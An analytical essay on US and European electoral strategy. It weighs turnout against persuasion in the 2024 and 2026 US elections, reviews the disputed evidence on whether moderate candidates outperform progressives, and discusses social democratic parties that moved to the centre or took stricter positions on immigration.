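In 2024, changes in both turnout and vote choice helped Donald Trump. Pew Research Center's *How Changes in Turnout and Vote Choice Powered Trump’s Victory in 2024* estimates that he kept 85% of his 2020 voters, while 11% stayed home and 3% switched to Kamala Harris. Harris kept a smaller share of Joe Biden's 2020 voters.

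According to Catalist's figures in Souls and Liberty's *The “What Happened In 2024” Report*, Harris did about two points worse than Biden had among the 126 million people who voted in both 2020 and 2024. If Trump gained what she lost, her margin in this group fell by four points. The group made up about five sixths of the electorate, so this would account for more than half of the six-point swing in the national margin. Harris also won less than half of the 26 million new voters.

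Turnout fell sharply in Democratic states such as New York and California in 2024, and many Democrats blamed Harris's defeat on supporters who stayed home. Split Ticket's *Turnout In The 2024 Election* (2025) points out that turnout held up or rose in swing states. It also cites evidence that nonvoters leaned towards Trump, so he would have won by more if everyone had voted. Some of the Biden voters who stayed home did not support Harris, so getting them to the polls would not necessarily have helped her.

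### The 2026 midterms

Turnout played a larger part in the Democrats' victory two years later. About 49% of eligible voters voted, the second-highest rate in a midterm since 1914, according to Direct Message News' *Who actually stayed home in the midterms* (2026). It reports a J.L. Partners poll in which 35% of Trump's 2024 voters had stayed home and 8% had switched to the Democrats. For every 100 Trump voters, then, staying home cut the Republican margin by 35 votes and switching cut it by 16. Some Harris voters also stayed home, which reduced the Democrats' gain.

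Bronner (2026), in *Turnout or persuasion?*, used precinct results to model the change in thirteen Senate races since the 2024 presidential election.

| State | Shift in margin towards Democrats | Share of gain from turnout | Share of gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 26 points | 53% | 32% |
| North Carolina | 23 points | 75% | 17% |
| Georgia | 20 points | 57% | 38% |
| Iowa | 18 points | 88% | 10% |
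| Michigan | 9 points | 110% | −27% |
| All thirteen | 6 to 26 points | 73% | 18% |

The Michigan figures mean that more Harris voters switched to the Republican than Trump voters to the Democrat, so turnout had to make up for the loss. When Bronner added Georgia's voter records to the model, the share from switching rose from 38% to about 45%, and he suspects his estimates for other states are also too low. Exit polls show similar results. In Political Wire's *How Democrats Won Over These Trump Voters* (2026), the Democratic strategist Dan Pfeiffer notes that 7% of Trump's 2024 voters backed a Democrat, slightly fewer than the 8% of Trump voters who did so in 2018.

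Michigan is the most useful of these states for judging the base strategy, because El-Sayed was the Democratic nominee. Bronner's figures imply that turnout improved the Democratic margin there by roughly 10 points, compared with about 14 in Texas and 17 in North Carolina. There was no sign of an unusual surge among Democratic voters. This is weak evidence, because Bronner's data cover only part of Michigan and nobody knows how a more moderate nominee would have done.

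The gains were also fairly even across the country. In *Turnout and the uniform partisan swing*, Grossmann (2026) interviewed the pollster Will Jordan, who found that almost every House district moved towards the Democrats and that few candidates did much better or worse than their party. If nominees' platforms had decided how many Democrats voted, the results would probably have varied more.

Anger at the president is a more likely cause. Half of Democratic voters in the J.L. Partners poll said they were voting against Trump rather than for their party's platform. In *Democracy, deportations were biggest drivers of Dem. turnout and vote-switching in 2026*, Morris (2026) estimates that turnout and switching were each large enough to count as a wave. He found that the same issues ranked highly for both, which suggests that Democrats did not need separate messages for the base and swing voters.

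Persuasion can also change turnout. Bronner describes a Trump voter who stays home as having moved part of the way towards the Democrats, and one who switches as having moved all the way. A moderate Democratic nominee might keep some Republicans at home by alarming them less, which would count as a change in turnout. So the fact that a large share of the gain came from turnout does not show that Democrats should have run further to the left.

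### Where mobilisation has most to offer

Mobilisation can still gain a party many votes, especially where many supporters have recently stopped voting or usually skip that kind of election. In recent midterms, the party out of power has usually kept 68% to 81% of its previous presidential vote in Senate races, by Bronner's count. Democrats kept 92% in 2026. In a state where Harris had won a million votes, keeping 92% instead of 75% meant 170,000 more votes, which changes the margin as much as persuading 85,000 Republican voters to switch.

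Studies of nominees cannot measure everything that brings supporters out. Hall and Thompson compared candidates who had just won primaries, so they could not measure any effect of years of organising that would have helped whichever candidate won the primary. They cite research in which a single attempt to get someone to vote raised turnout by about one percentage point, while a presidential campaign's combined efforts raised it by about eight.

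AAPCF's *2024 Voter File Analysis Executive Summary* (2025), based on work by a Democratic and a Republican data firm, attributes part of Trump's victory to years of Republican voter registration. It criticises Democrats for failing to respond, particularly among their core groups. But Republicans made some of their most valuable gains in communities where they had previously done badly, so they did more than turn out their base.

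Organisers also need to know which nonvoters favour their party, and this can change quickly. Nonvoters leaned towards Trump in 2024, but people who skipped that election and voted in 2026 backed Democratic House candidates by 30 points, compared with 11 points among people who had voted in 2024, according to New York Times figures in Political Wire's *Democrats Overwhelmingly Won Voters Who Skipped 2024* (2026). Those who had skipped 2024 were a small part of the 2026 electorate, and people who stayed home again may have had quite different views.

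## Do moderate candidates win more votes?

Even if a nominee's ideology does little to change who turns out, it may change how people vote. The extremism penalty is the share of the vote a candidate loses by standing further from the centre than an otherwise similar candidate. Most researchers accept that this penalty was once large in the United States. They disagree about how much of it remains, and both sides can cite new figures from the November 2026 midterms.

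### The penalty in older elections

Canes-Wrone, Brady and Cogan (2002), in *Out of Step, Out of Office*, studied House elections from 1956 to 1996. In every election, sitting members whose votes in Congress supported their party more strongly won a smaller share of the vote, allowing for the district's leanings, the quality of the challenger and campaign spending. The effect was about as large as those of other well-known influences on House elections, and it applied to members in safe seats too.

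*What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (Hall 2015) compares House primaries from 1980 to 2010 that a more extreme candidate narrowly won with those that one narrowly lost. Nominating the extremist cut the party's share of the general election vote by 9 to 13 points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points. These losses were so large that districts where Republicans nominated the more extreme candidate ended up, on average, with a more liberal record in Congress than districts where they nominated the more moderate one.

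There is reason to doubt that the effects are this large. Hall used the same design as in the later study with Thompson, where the districts that chose extremists were less favourable to the party from the start.

The penalty has also shrunk. Utych (2020), in *Man Bites Blue Dog*, found that moderates in both parties used to have an advantage in congressional elections but that it had disappeared in recent years. Bonica and Grumbach (2026) similarly argue in Boston Review that House elections have become referendums on the national parties, so a candidate's own positions count for less. Even Bazelon, Pope and Kerr (2025), who argue for moderation in *Deciding to Win*, report that results for Congress now follow the presidential vote much more closely than they used to. When few people split their tickets, a candidate's own platform affects few votes.

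### How analysts build a WAR score

Much of the recent argument is about wins above replacement (WAR), a statistic borrowed from baseball. It estimates how much better a candidate did than an ordinary candidate of the same party would have done in the same seat. As Noahpinion's *Moderation is good for its own sake* explains, analysts use two regressions. They use the first to predict each result from facts about the seat and the year, and the difference between the actual and predicted result is the candidate's WAR. They use the second to check whether moderates have higher WAR.

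Suppose a Democratic House member represents a district that Harris lost by 4 points. The country has since moved 6 points towards the Democrats, incumbents usually gain 5 points of margin, and her fundraising adds another 1. An ordinary Democrat in her position should win by 8. If she wins by 11, her WAR is +3.

Every number in that sum is an estimate, and the result depends on which ones the analyst includes. Without the adjustment for incumbency, her WAR would be +8. Bonica and Grumbach estimate that incumbency adds 2 to 3 points of vote share, or 4 to 6 points of margin, which is more than most estimates of the effect of moderation.

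Adjusting for incumbency and money can also remove part of the effect of moderation. If moderation helped a candidate win her seat, then part of her advantage as an incumbent comes from moderation. Part of her fundraising does too, if donors give more to candidates who look likely to win. An analyst who makes these adjustments may therefore understate the value of moderation, and one who leaves them out may overstate it.

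Moderates and progressives also run in different places. Holtz found that almost all progressive nominees in 2026 ran in safe Democratic seats. If nearly all Democrats in conservative seats are moderates, and they do well there, the first regression may estimate that such seats favor Democrats more than their presidential vote suggests, and so attribute votes that the candidates won to the seats. Noahpinion raises the separate possibility that a moderate who does well in a conservative district would do worse than a progressive in a left-wing one.

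Joe Manchin, a conservative Democrat, won Senate races in West Virginia long after the state had turned Republican. When he retired, the Democrats nominated another moderate, Glenn Elliott, who lost by 40 points. Bonica and Grumbach take this as evidence that Manchin won because he had spent decades building a personal reputation and because voters believed his moderation was sincere, a belief that an ordinary nominee can't earn in one campaign.

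WAR scores are also noisy, because a candidate faces voters only once every two years or more. Split Ticket's *Electability, Ideology, and the 2022 Midterms* (2023) found that about half of a candidate's 2020 score carried over to 2022. The other half was presumably luck or circumstances that the model missed. But some scores are very steady. Brian Fitzpatrick, a moderate Republican from Pennsylvania, ran more than 10 points ahead of expectations in 2018, 2020 and 2022, while Alex Mooney, a Republican from West Virginia, ran 9 or 10 points behind in all three.

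### Who counts as a moderate?

The usual measure of a politician's ideology is DW-NOMINATE, which places members of Congress near each other if they tend to vote the same way. Using that measure, Split Ticket found a clear link between moderation and WAR among Republicans but almost none among Democrats. However, its *Are Moderates More Electable?* (2025) points out that DW-NOMINATE also rates Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a well-known left-wing Democrat, as more moderate than Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House. Members on the left sometimes vote against their party because a bill doesn't go far enough, and DW-NOMINATE doesn't distinguish those votes from votes against a bill for going too far.

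Split Ticket therefore sorts members by the caucus they join. Among Democrats, the Blue Dogs are the most conservative, the New Democrats are in the middle and the Progressive Caucus is on the left. Among Republicans, the Main Street group is more moderate than the Freedom Caucus. This is closer to what most people mean by "moderate", but it covers only sitting members. Hall and Snyder object to studies that leave out losing candidates. Extreme candidates who would have done badly in swing seats may never have reached Congress, so the penalty for extremism may look too small when measured only among sitting members.

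Researchers can also estimate the ideology of losing candidates, using their donors, their websites or what voters think of them. Tausanovitch and Warshaw compared six such measures in *Estimating Candidates' Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*. None was good at predicting how candidates would vote in Congress compared with others in their own party. The measures distinguish Democrats from Republicans well, but the dispute over moderation is about differences within a party.

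A broad enough definition of "moderate" can also make the claim true by definition. Bazelon and colleagues define it as taking popular positions on the issues voters care about most and breaking with the party where its position is unpopular. That doesn't always mean taking the centrist position, and they praise Bernie Sanders's approach before 2020. It would be surprising if taking popular positions lost votes, so Morris (2025), in *Data over dogma*, calls the argument borderline tautological. This definition also does little to settle whether a party should move to the middle of a left-right line, because many voters who look moderate hold a mixture of extreme views, as the political scientist David Broockman has shown. For example, a voter might want both to confiscate billionaires' wealth and to ban abortion.

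### The dispute of 2025

Split Ticket found that in every election from 2018 to 2024, the more moderate a caucus was, the better its members did on average. In 2018, Blue Dogs ran 4.8 points ahead of expectations and 5 points ahead of the Progressive Caucus. Main Street Republicans ran 2.7 points ahead of expectations that year and almost 4 points ahead of the Freedom Caucus. In 2022, the gap between the two Republican groups was 5 points. By 2024, Main Street Republicans no longer beat expectations, but they still did better than the Freedom Caucus.

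An analysis in The Argument gives similar figures. Moderate Democrats' margins were nearly 4 points better than those of progressives. At the extremes, 20 candidates endorsed by the Blue Dogs did nearly 9 points better than nine endorsed by the left-wing group Justice Democrats. Moderates had a smaller advantage among Republicans. According to the article, Republican moderates like Fitzpatrick are becoming rare because a Republican can hardly win a primary without aligning with Trump.

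Split Ticket accepts that its figures do not prove that moderation causes the advantage. The wings of each party may tend to nominate people with poor political instincts. If so, a party would still have reason to be wary of such nominees, but they could not gain the votes back by changing their platforms.

Bonica and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of candidates' ideology in *The Electoral Consequences of Ideological Persuasion* by comparing races on the same ballot in the same precinct from 2016 to 2022. Because the same people voted in each race, differences in turnout or in the seat could not explain the results. When the midpoint between two candidates shifted against one of them by one standard deviation, that candidate lost an average of 0.6 percentage points of the vote. Since the midpoint moves only half as far as a candidate does, shifting it by one standard deviation would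 take a large change of platform.

Morris's model, published in August 2025, estimated that a moderate Democrat's margin would be 1 to 1.5 points better than the median Democrat's, with a range from 10 points better to 8 points worse. Morris concluded that this uncertainty made the estimate practically useless for planning a campaign, and that parties had better options, such as raising money and finding experienced candidates. Yglesias (2025) disagreed in *Moderation is not overrated*. By Noahpinion's account, he replied that even a small gain is worth having.

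Both have a point, because they have different decisions in mind. A likely gain of 1 point that could easily be a loss of 5 is a poor guide for one candidate, but a party with many candidates can expect much of the luck to cancel out. If the range describes what might happen to one candidate, and candidates' luck is independent, the range for the average of 40 candidates would be only from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about 2.5.

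Bonica and Grumbach's essay is the fullest attack on the case for moderation. They found that less than a third of Split Ticket's WAR score came from candidates doing better than their party's presidential nominee, and that the rest came from unpublished adjustments. A WAR score is supposed to include adjustments, so the share alone proves little, but outsiders can't check them unless they are published. Lakshya Jain, a Split Ticket co-founder, replied that the disputed adjustments were tiny and did not affect the main result, according to Noahpinion.

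Bonica and Grumbach also compared moderates who narrowly beat progressives in primaries with progressives who narrowly beat moderates. The moderates did no better in the general election. This is the strongest design in the dispute, but Hall and Thompson found that such close primaries are too rare to measure effects to within a couple of points. A test like this can rule out the penalties of 9 to 13 points that Hall found, but it could probably not distinguish a one-point penalty from none.

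Other evidence in the essay is weaker. Of 22 Democratic members who lost competitive seats between 2016 and 2024, 21 were moderates, but moderates hold most competitive seats, so they will suffer most of the losses. Bonica and Grumbach also cite Jared Golden, a moderate Democrat from a Maine district that voted for Trump. By October 2025 only 16% of his constituents viewed him favourably, and he decided not to run again. Golden had been one of the best performers in WAR tables for years, so strong election results did not guarantee that his base or swing voters would stay with him.

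In the Boston Review replies, Yglesias put the gain from moderation at one to two points of vote share and argued that this would have been enough to flip important seats. Bonica and Grumbach answered that their best estimate was less than half a point, and that moderation would have flipped none of the close House races of 2024. The historian Eric Rauchway largely agreed with them and added that the positions centrists recommend are often neither moderate nor popular.

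Some participants in this debate have a stake in the answer. Welcome, which published *Deciding to Win*, supports centrist Democratic candidates, and its figures on candidates' performance come from Split Ticket, so they aren't independent confirmation of Split Ticket's results. Bonica and Grumbach are academics, but they also advocate a different strategy, built on fighting corruption.

### The estimates on one scale

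Some analysts report the effect of moderation in points of vote share and others in points of margin, which gives a number twice as large for the same votes. The table converts everything to margin. Analysts also compare candidates with different ideological gaps between them.

| Estimate | What it compares | Moderates' advantage, in points of margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, 1980–2010 | Moderate and extreme winners of close House primaries | 18 to 26 |
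| Split Ticket, 2018 | Blue Dogs and Progressive Caucus members | 5 |
| The Argument | Moderate and progressive Democrats | Nearly 4 |
| Morris | Moderate and median Democrats | 1 to 1.5 |
| *The Electoral Consequences of Ideological Persuasion*, 2016–2022 | Midpoints one standard deviation apart | 1.2 |
| Bonica and Grumbach | A candidate who moderates | Less than 1 |

Recent estimates are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Morris compares moderates with Democrats in the middle of the party, while The Argument compares them with progressives, who are further from moderates. Yglesias (2026), in *Twenty-three points on the midterms and the narrative*, calls this a "double gap". If progressives also do 1 to 1.5 points worse than the median Democrat, Morris's figures imply a gap of 2 to 3 points between progressives and moderates.

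The advantage may not grow steadily as candidates become more moderate, though. In Split Ticket's 2018 figures, New Democrats did only slightly better than progressives, and nearly all of the difference was between New Democrats and Blue Dogs. If that is typical, a progressive gains few votes by moving to the middle of the party, and most of the gain goes to the few candidates who openly break with it.

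Experiments suggest that voters care a great deal about candidates' platforms when they know them. *What Do We Learn From a Decade of Candidate Choice Conjoint Experiments?* (Coppock, Blyth and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 243 studies from 52 countries in which people chose between two made-up candidates whose party, policies, race, age and other traits varied at random. In the American studies, when party and policy conflicted, people typically preferred a candidate of the other party who shared their views to one of their own party who did not.

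Few real voters behave like this, perhaps because they don't see a list of each candidate's positions. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Bonica and Grumbach found the smallest effect when they measured ideology by how voters saw the candidates. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* describes survey research with a similar result, in which a candidate whom voters saw as extreme gained about as much from some people as she lost from others. On that evidence, an extreme candidate's overall result depends on how many voters of each party live in the district.

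### The midterms of 2026

The Democrats gained about 41 House seats, eight Senate seats and five governorships in November 2026. Progressives took Senate seats in Michigan, Minnesota and Maine, and more moderate Democrats won in Texas, Iowa and Kansas. Kansas had not elected a Democratic senator since 1932. Cameron (2026), in *Democrats are divided over what midterm victory means*, reports that some in the party saw the results as proof that progressives could win nationally, while others saw them as proof that the moderate approach worked.

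Moderates won most of the seats that decided control of Congress, as The New York Times reported the day after the election (quoted in Political Wire's *Moderate Democrats Increase Their Clout*, 2026). But most of the candidates in those seats were moderates, so the count alone does not show that they did better than progressives would have.

*Moderates Made Democratic Majorities*, a memo by the centre-left advocacy group Third Way, uses vote margins to argue that moderate candidates win more votes. It came out the day after the election, before all the votes were counted.

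| Senate candidates | Margin compared with Harris in 2024 | Margin compared with the party's House vote in the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Seven moderates in states that Trump won | 21 points better | 5 points better |
| El-Sayed (Michigan), Flanagan (Minnesota) and Jackson (Maine) | 5 points better | 5 points worse |

The comparison with Harris is less useful because it includes the national swing to the Democrats, which *Who is the most electable?* (Masket 2026) puts at 14 points. By Third Way's own figures, the moderates who flipped House seats ran 15 points ahead of Harris on average, which is about the size of that swing. *Parties Are Electable, Not Candidates* (Bonica 2026) found that the biggest swings came in districts that were younger, more Hispanic and more urban, with fewer college graduates, so a state like Texas would probably have swung further than Minnesota whoever was on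 the ballot.

The comparison with the House vote removes much of this problem, but it covers only three candidates. Jackson ran 10 points behind the party's House vote, El-Sayed 2 and Flanagan 3. Jackson was running against Susan Collins, a Republican senator for 30 years with a long record of winning Democratic votes. Excluding Jackson, the average penalty is 2.5 points.

Bonica read nearly the same results as evidence that candidates hardly matter. Across ten key states, he found an average gap of 1.3 points between the party's statewide candidates and its House vote. Part of the disagreement arises because Third Way measures the gap in margin and Bonica measures it in vote share. Third Way reports that James Talarico, the Democratic winner in Texas, ran 6 points ahead of the party's House vote, and Bonica's equivalent figure is that he moved about 3% of voters. Bonica's average gap is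 therefore about 2.6 points of margin. Talarico also had an unusually weak opponent in Ken Paxton, whom his own party had impeached.

Comparing candidates who faced the same electorate on the same day avoids several of these difficulties. In Michigan, Minnesota, Maine and Florida, the Democrat running for governor was more moderate than the one running for the Senate. By Third Way's count, the candidates for governor did better by 4, 3, 11 and 2 points of margin, respectively. Without Maine, where the Senate candidate faced Susan Collins, the average is 3 points of margin, or 1.5 points of vote share. The candidates still faced different opponents and ran for different offices.

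In Florida, David Jolly, a former Republican congressman running for governor as a Democrat, did only 0.8 points of vote share better than Angie Nixon, a Democratic Senate candidate aligned with the Democratic Socialists of America. Bonica treats this as a sign that ideology barely mattered, since the two candidates were very different. Yglesias replies that they took nearly the same positions on everything except Israel, so they should have done about equally well if platforms matter. If he is right, voters responded to the candidates' promises rather than their labels, and comparisons of "progressives" with "moderates", including Third Way's, are a poor test of whether platforms matter.

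### Bruenig's objections

In *How Do You Know Which Candidates Performed Well?* (2026), the left-wing writer Matt Bruenig criticised most of the charts that people were sharing after the election. People's Policy Project, the think tank he runs, published the piece, and the socialist magazine Jacobin published the argument two days later.

The simplest charts add the national gain of 7.5 points to Harris's vote share in each state and label any candidate who fell short of that an underperformer. Bruenig objects that the same gain in points is harder to win in some districts than in others. To gain 10 points, a Democrat has to persuade half of the voters who didn't back Harris in a district where she got 80%, but only one in eight where she got 20%.

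This matters a lot when comparing House districts, because the factions run in very different seats. Bonica found that candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists and those backed by the Blue Dogs outperformed Harris by about the same vote share. If the socialist-backed candidates ran mostly in safe Democratic seats, they had to win over a larger fraction of the voters who hadn't backed Harris to make the same gain.

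Bruenig's correction matters much less in the Senate races. Harris won about 42% in Texas and 48% in Michigan. If an ordinary Democrat won over 13% of the remaining voters, she would gain 7.5 points in Texas and 6.8 in Michigan, a difference of about 1.5 points in margin. Talarico improved on Harris's margin by 26 points and El-Sayed by about 9, so the correction explains only a small part of the gap between them.

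Bruenig's other main objection is that these charts assume an ordinary Republican opponent. If Jackson falls 2 points short of the forecast, it could be because Jackson is weak or Collins is strong. The same problem affects nearly every figure above except those that average over many races. Bruenig concludes in Jacobin's *Did Moderate Democrats Really Outperform the Left?* (2026) that moderates have at best a minuscule advantage, too small to justify giving up policies such as Medicare for All. The objections show that the usual charts measure the advantage badly, but they don't show that it is near zero.

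The political scientist Alan Abramowitz ran a regression controlling for each state's presidential vote and for incumbency, and found that progressive Senate candidates lost more than 9 points of margin while moderates gained more than 6. Longman (2026), in *I Don’t Think Moderates Meaningfully Outperformed Progressives in 2026*, accepts that this probably reflects a real effect but objects that there were very few races. The 15-point gap is also well above the roughly 9 points that The Argument found between candidates backed by the Blue Dogs and those backed by Justice Democrats, which suggests that opponents and local circumstances account for part of it.

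### A forecast made in advance

In *What Kinds of Candidates Win Elections?*, a careful 2026 study, Michael Caley and Joel Wertheimer measure candidates' ideology from their campaign language instead of their voting records. They trained language models on campaign websites and advertisements to recognise how members of each House caucus talk, then scored every candidate by which caucus they sounded like. A Democrat who sounds like the Progressive Caucus counts as being on the party's flank, and one who sounds like the Blue Dogs counts as a moderate. The Republican equivalents are the Freedom Caucus and the Main Street group.

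They also changed the baseline, comparing candidates of the same party on the same ballot in the same precinct instead of measuring how far a seat had swung since the last election. If one Democrat wins a precinct by 75% to 25% and another wins it by 74% to 26%, the first has a WAR of 2 over the second. They then adjusted for incumbency and fundraising. This method accounts for moderates choosing easier or harder seats, but not for the strength of each opponent.

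Caley and Wertheimer published the model on Election Day, so they could not adjust it to fit the results. It identified 51 races in which one candidate should do better than another. In *2026 Election Recap I*, Caley and Wertheimer (2026) report that 46 of these races had results detailed enough to check, and that the model was right in 35. Coin tosses would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts. Both said they would have preferred the opposite result, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation.

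In 2026, however, the advantage shrank by almost half. A typical moderate's margin was perhaps 2.5 points better than that of a typical candidate from the party's flank, down from 4 to 5 points between 2020 and 2024. These two candidates were about three standard deviations apart on the model's ideology scale, so the earlier gap works out to about 1.5 points per standard deviation. Bonica and colleagues found a similar effect of 1.2 points using a different measure of ideology, although the two scales are not strictly comparable.

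Progressive and centrist candidates may also have moved closer together. Aronoff (2026), in *Leftists Weren't the Only Ones Who Moderated In the Midterms*, argues that progressives dropped some of their positions during the campaign and that centrists made concessions too. A smaller difference between the factions would give voters less reason to reward or punish either one.

Political Wire quotes Nate Cohn, the chief political analyst of The New York Times, as saying that the activist left won more races than ever, including its first big victory in a battleground state. But he also said that many of the Democrats' weakest results, given the year and the place, came where the party had chosen a progressive in a contested primary that summer.

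### Republicans in a bad year

Nearly all of this argument is among Democrats, but 2026 was a harder test for Republican moderates, who had to win despite a swing against their party. Governors Phil Scott of Vermont and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire both did. Collins lost, but Yglesias still considers her an outstanding performer. He makes the same point about Larry Hogan, a former governor of Maryland who lost a Senate race in 2024. WAR tables make Hogan's opponent, Angela Alsobrooks, look like a terrible politician, but the more likely explanation is that Hogan was an exceptionally good one.

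Yglesias blames Trump for a run of weak Republican Senate nominees, including Paxton, Mehmet Oz and Herschel Walker. They were weak for reasons other than ideology, such as scandal or inexperience. A party that puts loyalty to its leader first will tend to nominate both extreme and weak candidates, and a WAR score cannot easily separate the two problems.

### When two points matter

A small effect can decide close seats. Suppose that a more moderate nominee would add 2 points to a party's margin, and that the errors in forecasts of that margin have a standard deviation of 6 points.

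| Expected margin | Chance of winning | Chance with 2 more points |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 50% | 63% |
| 5 points behind | 20% | 31% |
| 10 points behind | 5% | 9% |
| 20 points behind | Less than 0.1% | 0.1% |

A party that nominated moderates in 30 tied races would win about four more of them. In 30 races where it was 20 points behind or ahead, it would almost certainly gain no seats. In safe seats, it could nominate whoever best represented its supporters and lose few votes.

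A party can gain votes by nominating a moderate only where it does not already have one. Bonica and Grumbach say that by 2024 moderates were already running in nearly every competitive district, which helps explain why none of those districts flipped in their calculation. A party in that position has already made most of the gains it could get by choosing different candidates.

A weak nominee who wins can still hurt the party in other races. El-Sayed won by seven points, so a penalty of 3 or 4 points did not change the result in Michigan. But Yglesias suggests that if the sitting senator, Gary Peters, had run again, the party could have spent its Michigan money in Florida, where it lost.

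### One candidate or the whole party

None of these estimates measures what a party would gain if all of its candidates moved to the centre. WAR compares a candidate with an ordinary member of the same party in the same year. If every Democrat moderated and gained 5 points, the ordinary Democrat would also be 5 points stronger, so nobody's WAR would change.

The gain from moderating could be larger for a party than for a candidate. Yglesias argues, as do Bazelon and colleagues, that moderate Democrats are held back by a national party that voters think is too liberal. In a September 2025 poll that *Deciding to Win* cites, 54% of voters said the Democrats were too liberal, and 49% said the Republicans were too conservative. If people mostly vote for a party, its reputation should matter more than any nominee's. Bonica's slogan that parties, not candidates, are electable is compatible with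 this, although he uses it to argue that fights between the party's factions are a distraction.

It could also be smaller, because the base may react differently. A left-wing Democrat in California may not mind a moderate senator from Texas who gives her party a majority, but may object strongly if the whole party, including her own representative, adopts his platform. Some of the loyalty in these results comes from voters who still saw the national party as their own, and none of the studies measures what would happen if they stopped seeing it that way.

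There have been too few presidential elections to measure the effect of a party's position. Bonica and Grumbach note that Harris moved towards the centre in 2024 and lost. Noahpinion replies that she might have lost by more if she hadn't, and that Barack Obama may have been able to run further to the left in 2008 because voters were already angry about the Iraq war and the financial crisis. *Deciding to Win* reports that most voters saw the Democratic nominee as too liberal in the party's two most recent losses but not in its two most recent wins. But voters who have turned against a candidate for other reasons may be quicker to call her extreme.

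The best target for a whole party also differs slightly from the national median. In a discussion of *The WAR war and the electoral benefits of running more moderate candidates* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman notes that Republicans have won national elections with less than half of the two-party vote. Bazelon and colleagues calculate that the middle Senate seat is 2.8 points to the right of the country. Democrats who won over the median American voter through equal gains in every state would still fall short of a Senate majority.

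## What happens in multiparty systems when a party moves to the centre?

In a country with several serious parties, supporters who dislike their party's move to the centre can switch to another party on their side that already has seats, instead of abstaining. In models of third-party entry, the main parties can keep a newcomer out by standing far enough apart, but in much of Europe the newcomers entered long ago.

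Suppose a centre-left party has one rival on its right and another on its left. By moving to the centre, it wins *s* voters from the right-wing rival and loses *k* voters to the left-wing one. As in a two-party contest, its margin over the right-wing rival changes by 2*s* − *k*. But its margin over the left-wing rival changes by *s* − 2*k*, because each voter it loses to that rival also adds one to the rival's total. If *s* is 4 and *k* is 6, its margin over the right-wing rival improves by 2 and its margin over the left-wing rival worsens by 8. The move can therefore save seats where the main local rival is on the right and lose them where it is on the left.

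Under first-past-the-post, where the candidate with the most votes in each district wins, losing supporters can also cost a party the seat. Suppose the centre-left party has 38% in a district, the right-wing party 34% and the left-wing party 12%. The centre-left party moves to the centre, gaining 2 points from the right-wing party but losing 9 to the left-wing party. The right-wing party then wins the seat by 32% to 31%, even though the combined vote of the two left parties has risen from 50% to 52%. Under proportional representation, where seats roughly follow votes, those two parties could govern together.

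### Social democrats after the Third Way

In the late 1990s, social democrats governed twelve of the fifteen countries then in the European Union. Many of them had accepted more market-friendly economic policies, an approach known as the Third Way. Karreth, Polk and Allen found in 2013 that moving to the centre won the German, Swedish and British parties more centrist voters at first. In later elections the parties lost voters from both the centre and the left, a pattern the researchers call "catch and release".

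A chapter in *Determinants of Electoral Outcomes for Social Democratic Parties and the Left*, edited by Häusermann and Kitschelt (2024), tests this pattern on 50 elections in 16 countries, nearly all between 1996 and 2013. Most of the countries are in Western Europe, and the others include Australia, Canada and New Zealand. After each election, survey respondents reported how they had voted in it and in the one before. The researchers used manifestos to measure how far each main left party had moved before the earlier election, then used the survey answers to see what its voters did at the later one.

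Dreyer and Bauer could not tell whether parties were losing votes to rivals or to abstention, but these surveys record both. Of every 100 people who had voted for the main left party, about 75 did so again, 8 switched to a smaller left-wing party, 11 switched to the right and 6 stayed home. The figures rely on people remembering their previous vote correctly.

After a party moved to the right on economic policy, its past voters were almost four percentage points less likely to vote for it again. More of them switched to smaller left-wing parties, and the move led just under one in a hundred to switch to the right. Left-wing voters were the most likely to leave, while centrists showed no consistent reaction. After a move to the right on cultural issues such as immigration and traditional values, past voters were almost two points more likely to stay, though some still left for smaller left-wing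 parties.

The four-point fall is in the share of previous voters a party keeps, so a party with 35% of the vote would lose about 1.4 points. The chapter overstates the possible loss by treating the fall as four points of vote share. A loss of 1.4 points could still cancel the original gain. Suppose a party rises from 33% to 35% by moderating. If it keeps 71% of its voters at the next election instead of the usual 75%, it gets about 24.9 points from them. If it had not moved, it would have kept 75% of 33, or about 24.8. By the second election the party has lost its advantage but is no worse off than if it had never moved, and it may have spent a term in government.

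The design also leaves out any new voters the party attracts at the second election. That may be why Adams and Somer-Topcu (2009), who studied parties' total votes, found that moderating brought small gains one election later.

The results differ where voters have fewer parties to choose from. In Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, past voters were more likely to stay after a party moderated on economic policy, and more likely to leave after it moderated on cultural policy. This result is the most relevant to Britain, but it is based on six elections. Australia does not use first-past-the-post, although the researchers group it with countries that do. Its voters rank the candidates and must vote by law. The British data do not cover Tony Blair's main move to the centre, between 1992 and 1997, because that would have required a survey from the 2001 election.

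When a left-wing party moves to the centre and loses voters to other left-wing parties, the left as a whole need not suffer. In one study, moderation on economic policy did not drive voters away from the left altogether. After moderation on cultural policy, voters who did not see themselves as left-wing were more likely to stay with a left-wing party.

### Does it help to copy the radical right on immigration?

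Since the 1990s, radical right parties have won many votes by opposing immigration, and mainstream parties have often responded by taking stricter positions on it themselves. Political scientists call this accommodation. Studies of accommodation seem to contradict one another, partly because they measure different things.

*Does accommodation work?*, by Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi, finds no evidence that the radical right loses votes when mainstream parties become stricter on immigration, and some signs that more voters switch to it. One likely reason is that voters already associate immigration with the radical right. A mainstream party that talks about immigration more draws attention to an issue on which many voters trust its rival.

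Other researchers have measured whether the mainstream party itself gains. Spoon and Klüver reported in 2020 that left-wing mainstream parties do better after becoming stricter on immigration. The same year, Abou-Chadi and Wagner found no evidence that social democrats gain from more authoritarian, nationalist or anti-EU positions. They had earlier found that social democrats can win votes by promising investment in people's skills and productivity while taking liberal positions on social issues, as long as strong unions do not oppose them.

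In an experiment around the 2019 Danish election, Hjorth and Larsen (2022) found that a social democratic party with a stricter position on immigration attracted opponents of immigration and repelled its supporters. But the voters it repelled mostly went to other left-wing parties that would back a social democratic government, so total support for such a government rose. For example, if the party won 5 points from the right and lost 6 to its allies, it would shrink by 1 point while the left as a whole grew by 5.

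The Danish strategy depends on an electoral system that turns votes for allies into seats, and on allies that will support the government. In Britain, a vote that moves from Labour to the Greens may help elect a candidate from the radical right. The evidence from the sixteen countries also gives only limited support for accommodation, because nearly all of it predates the rise in asylum applications in 2015 and 2016.

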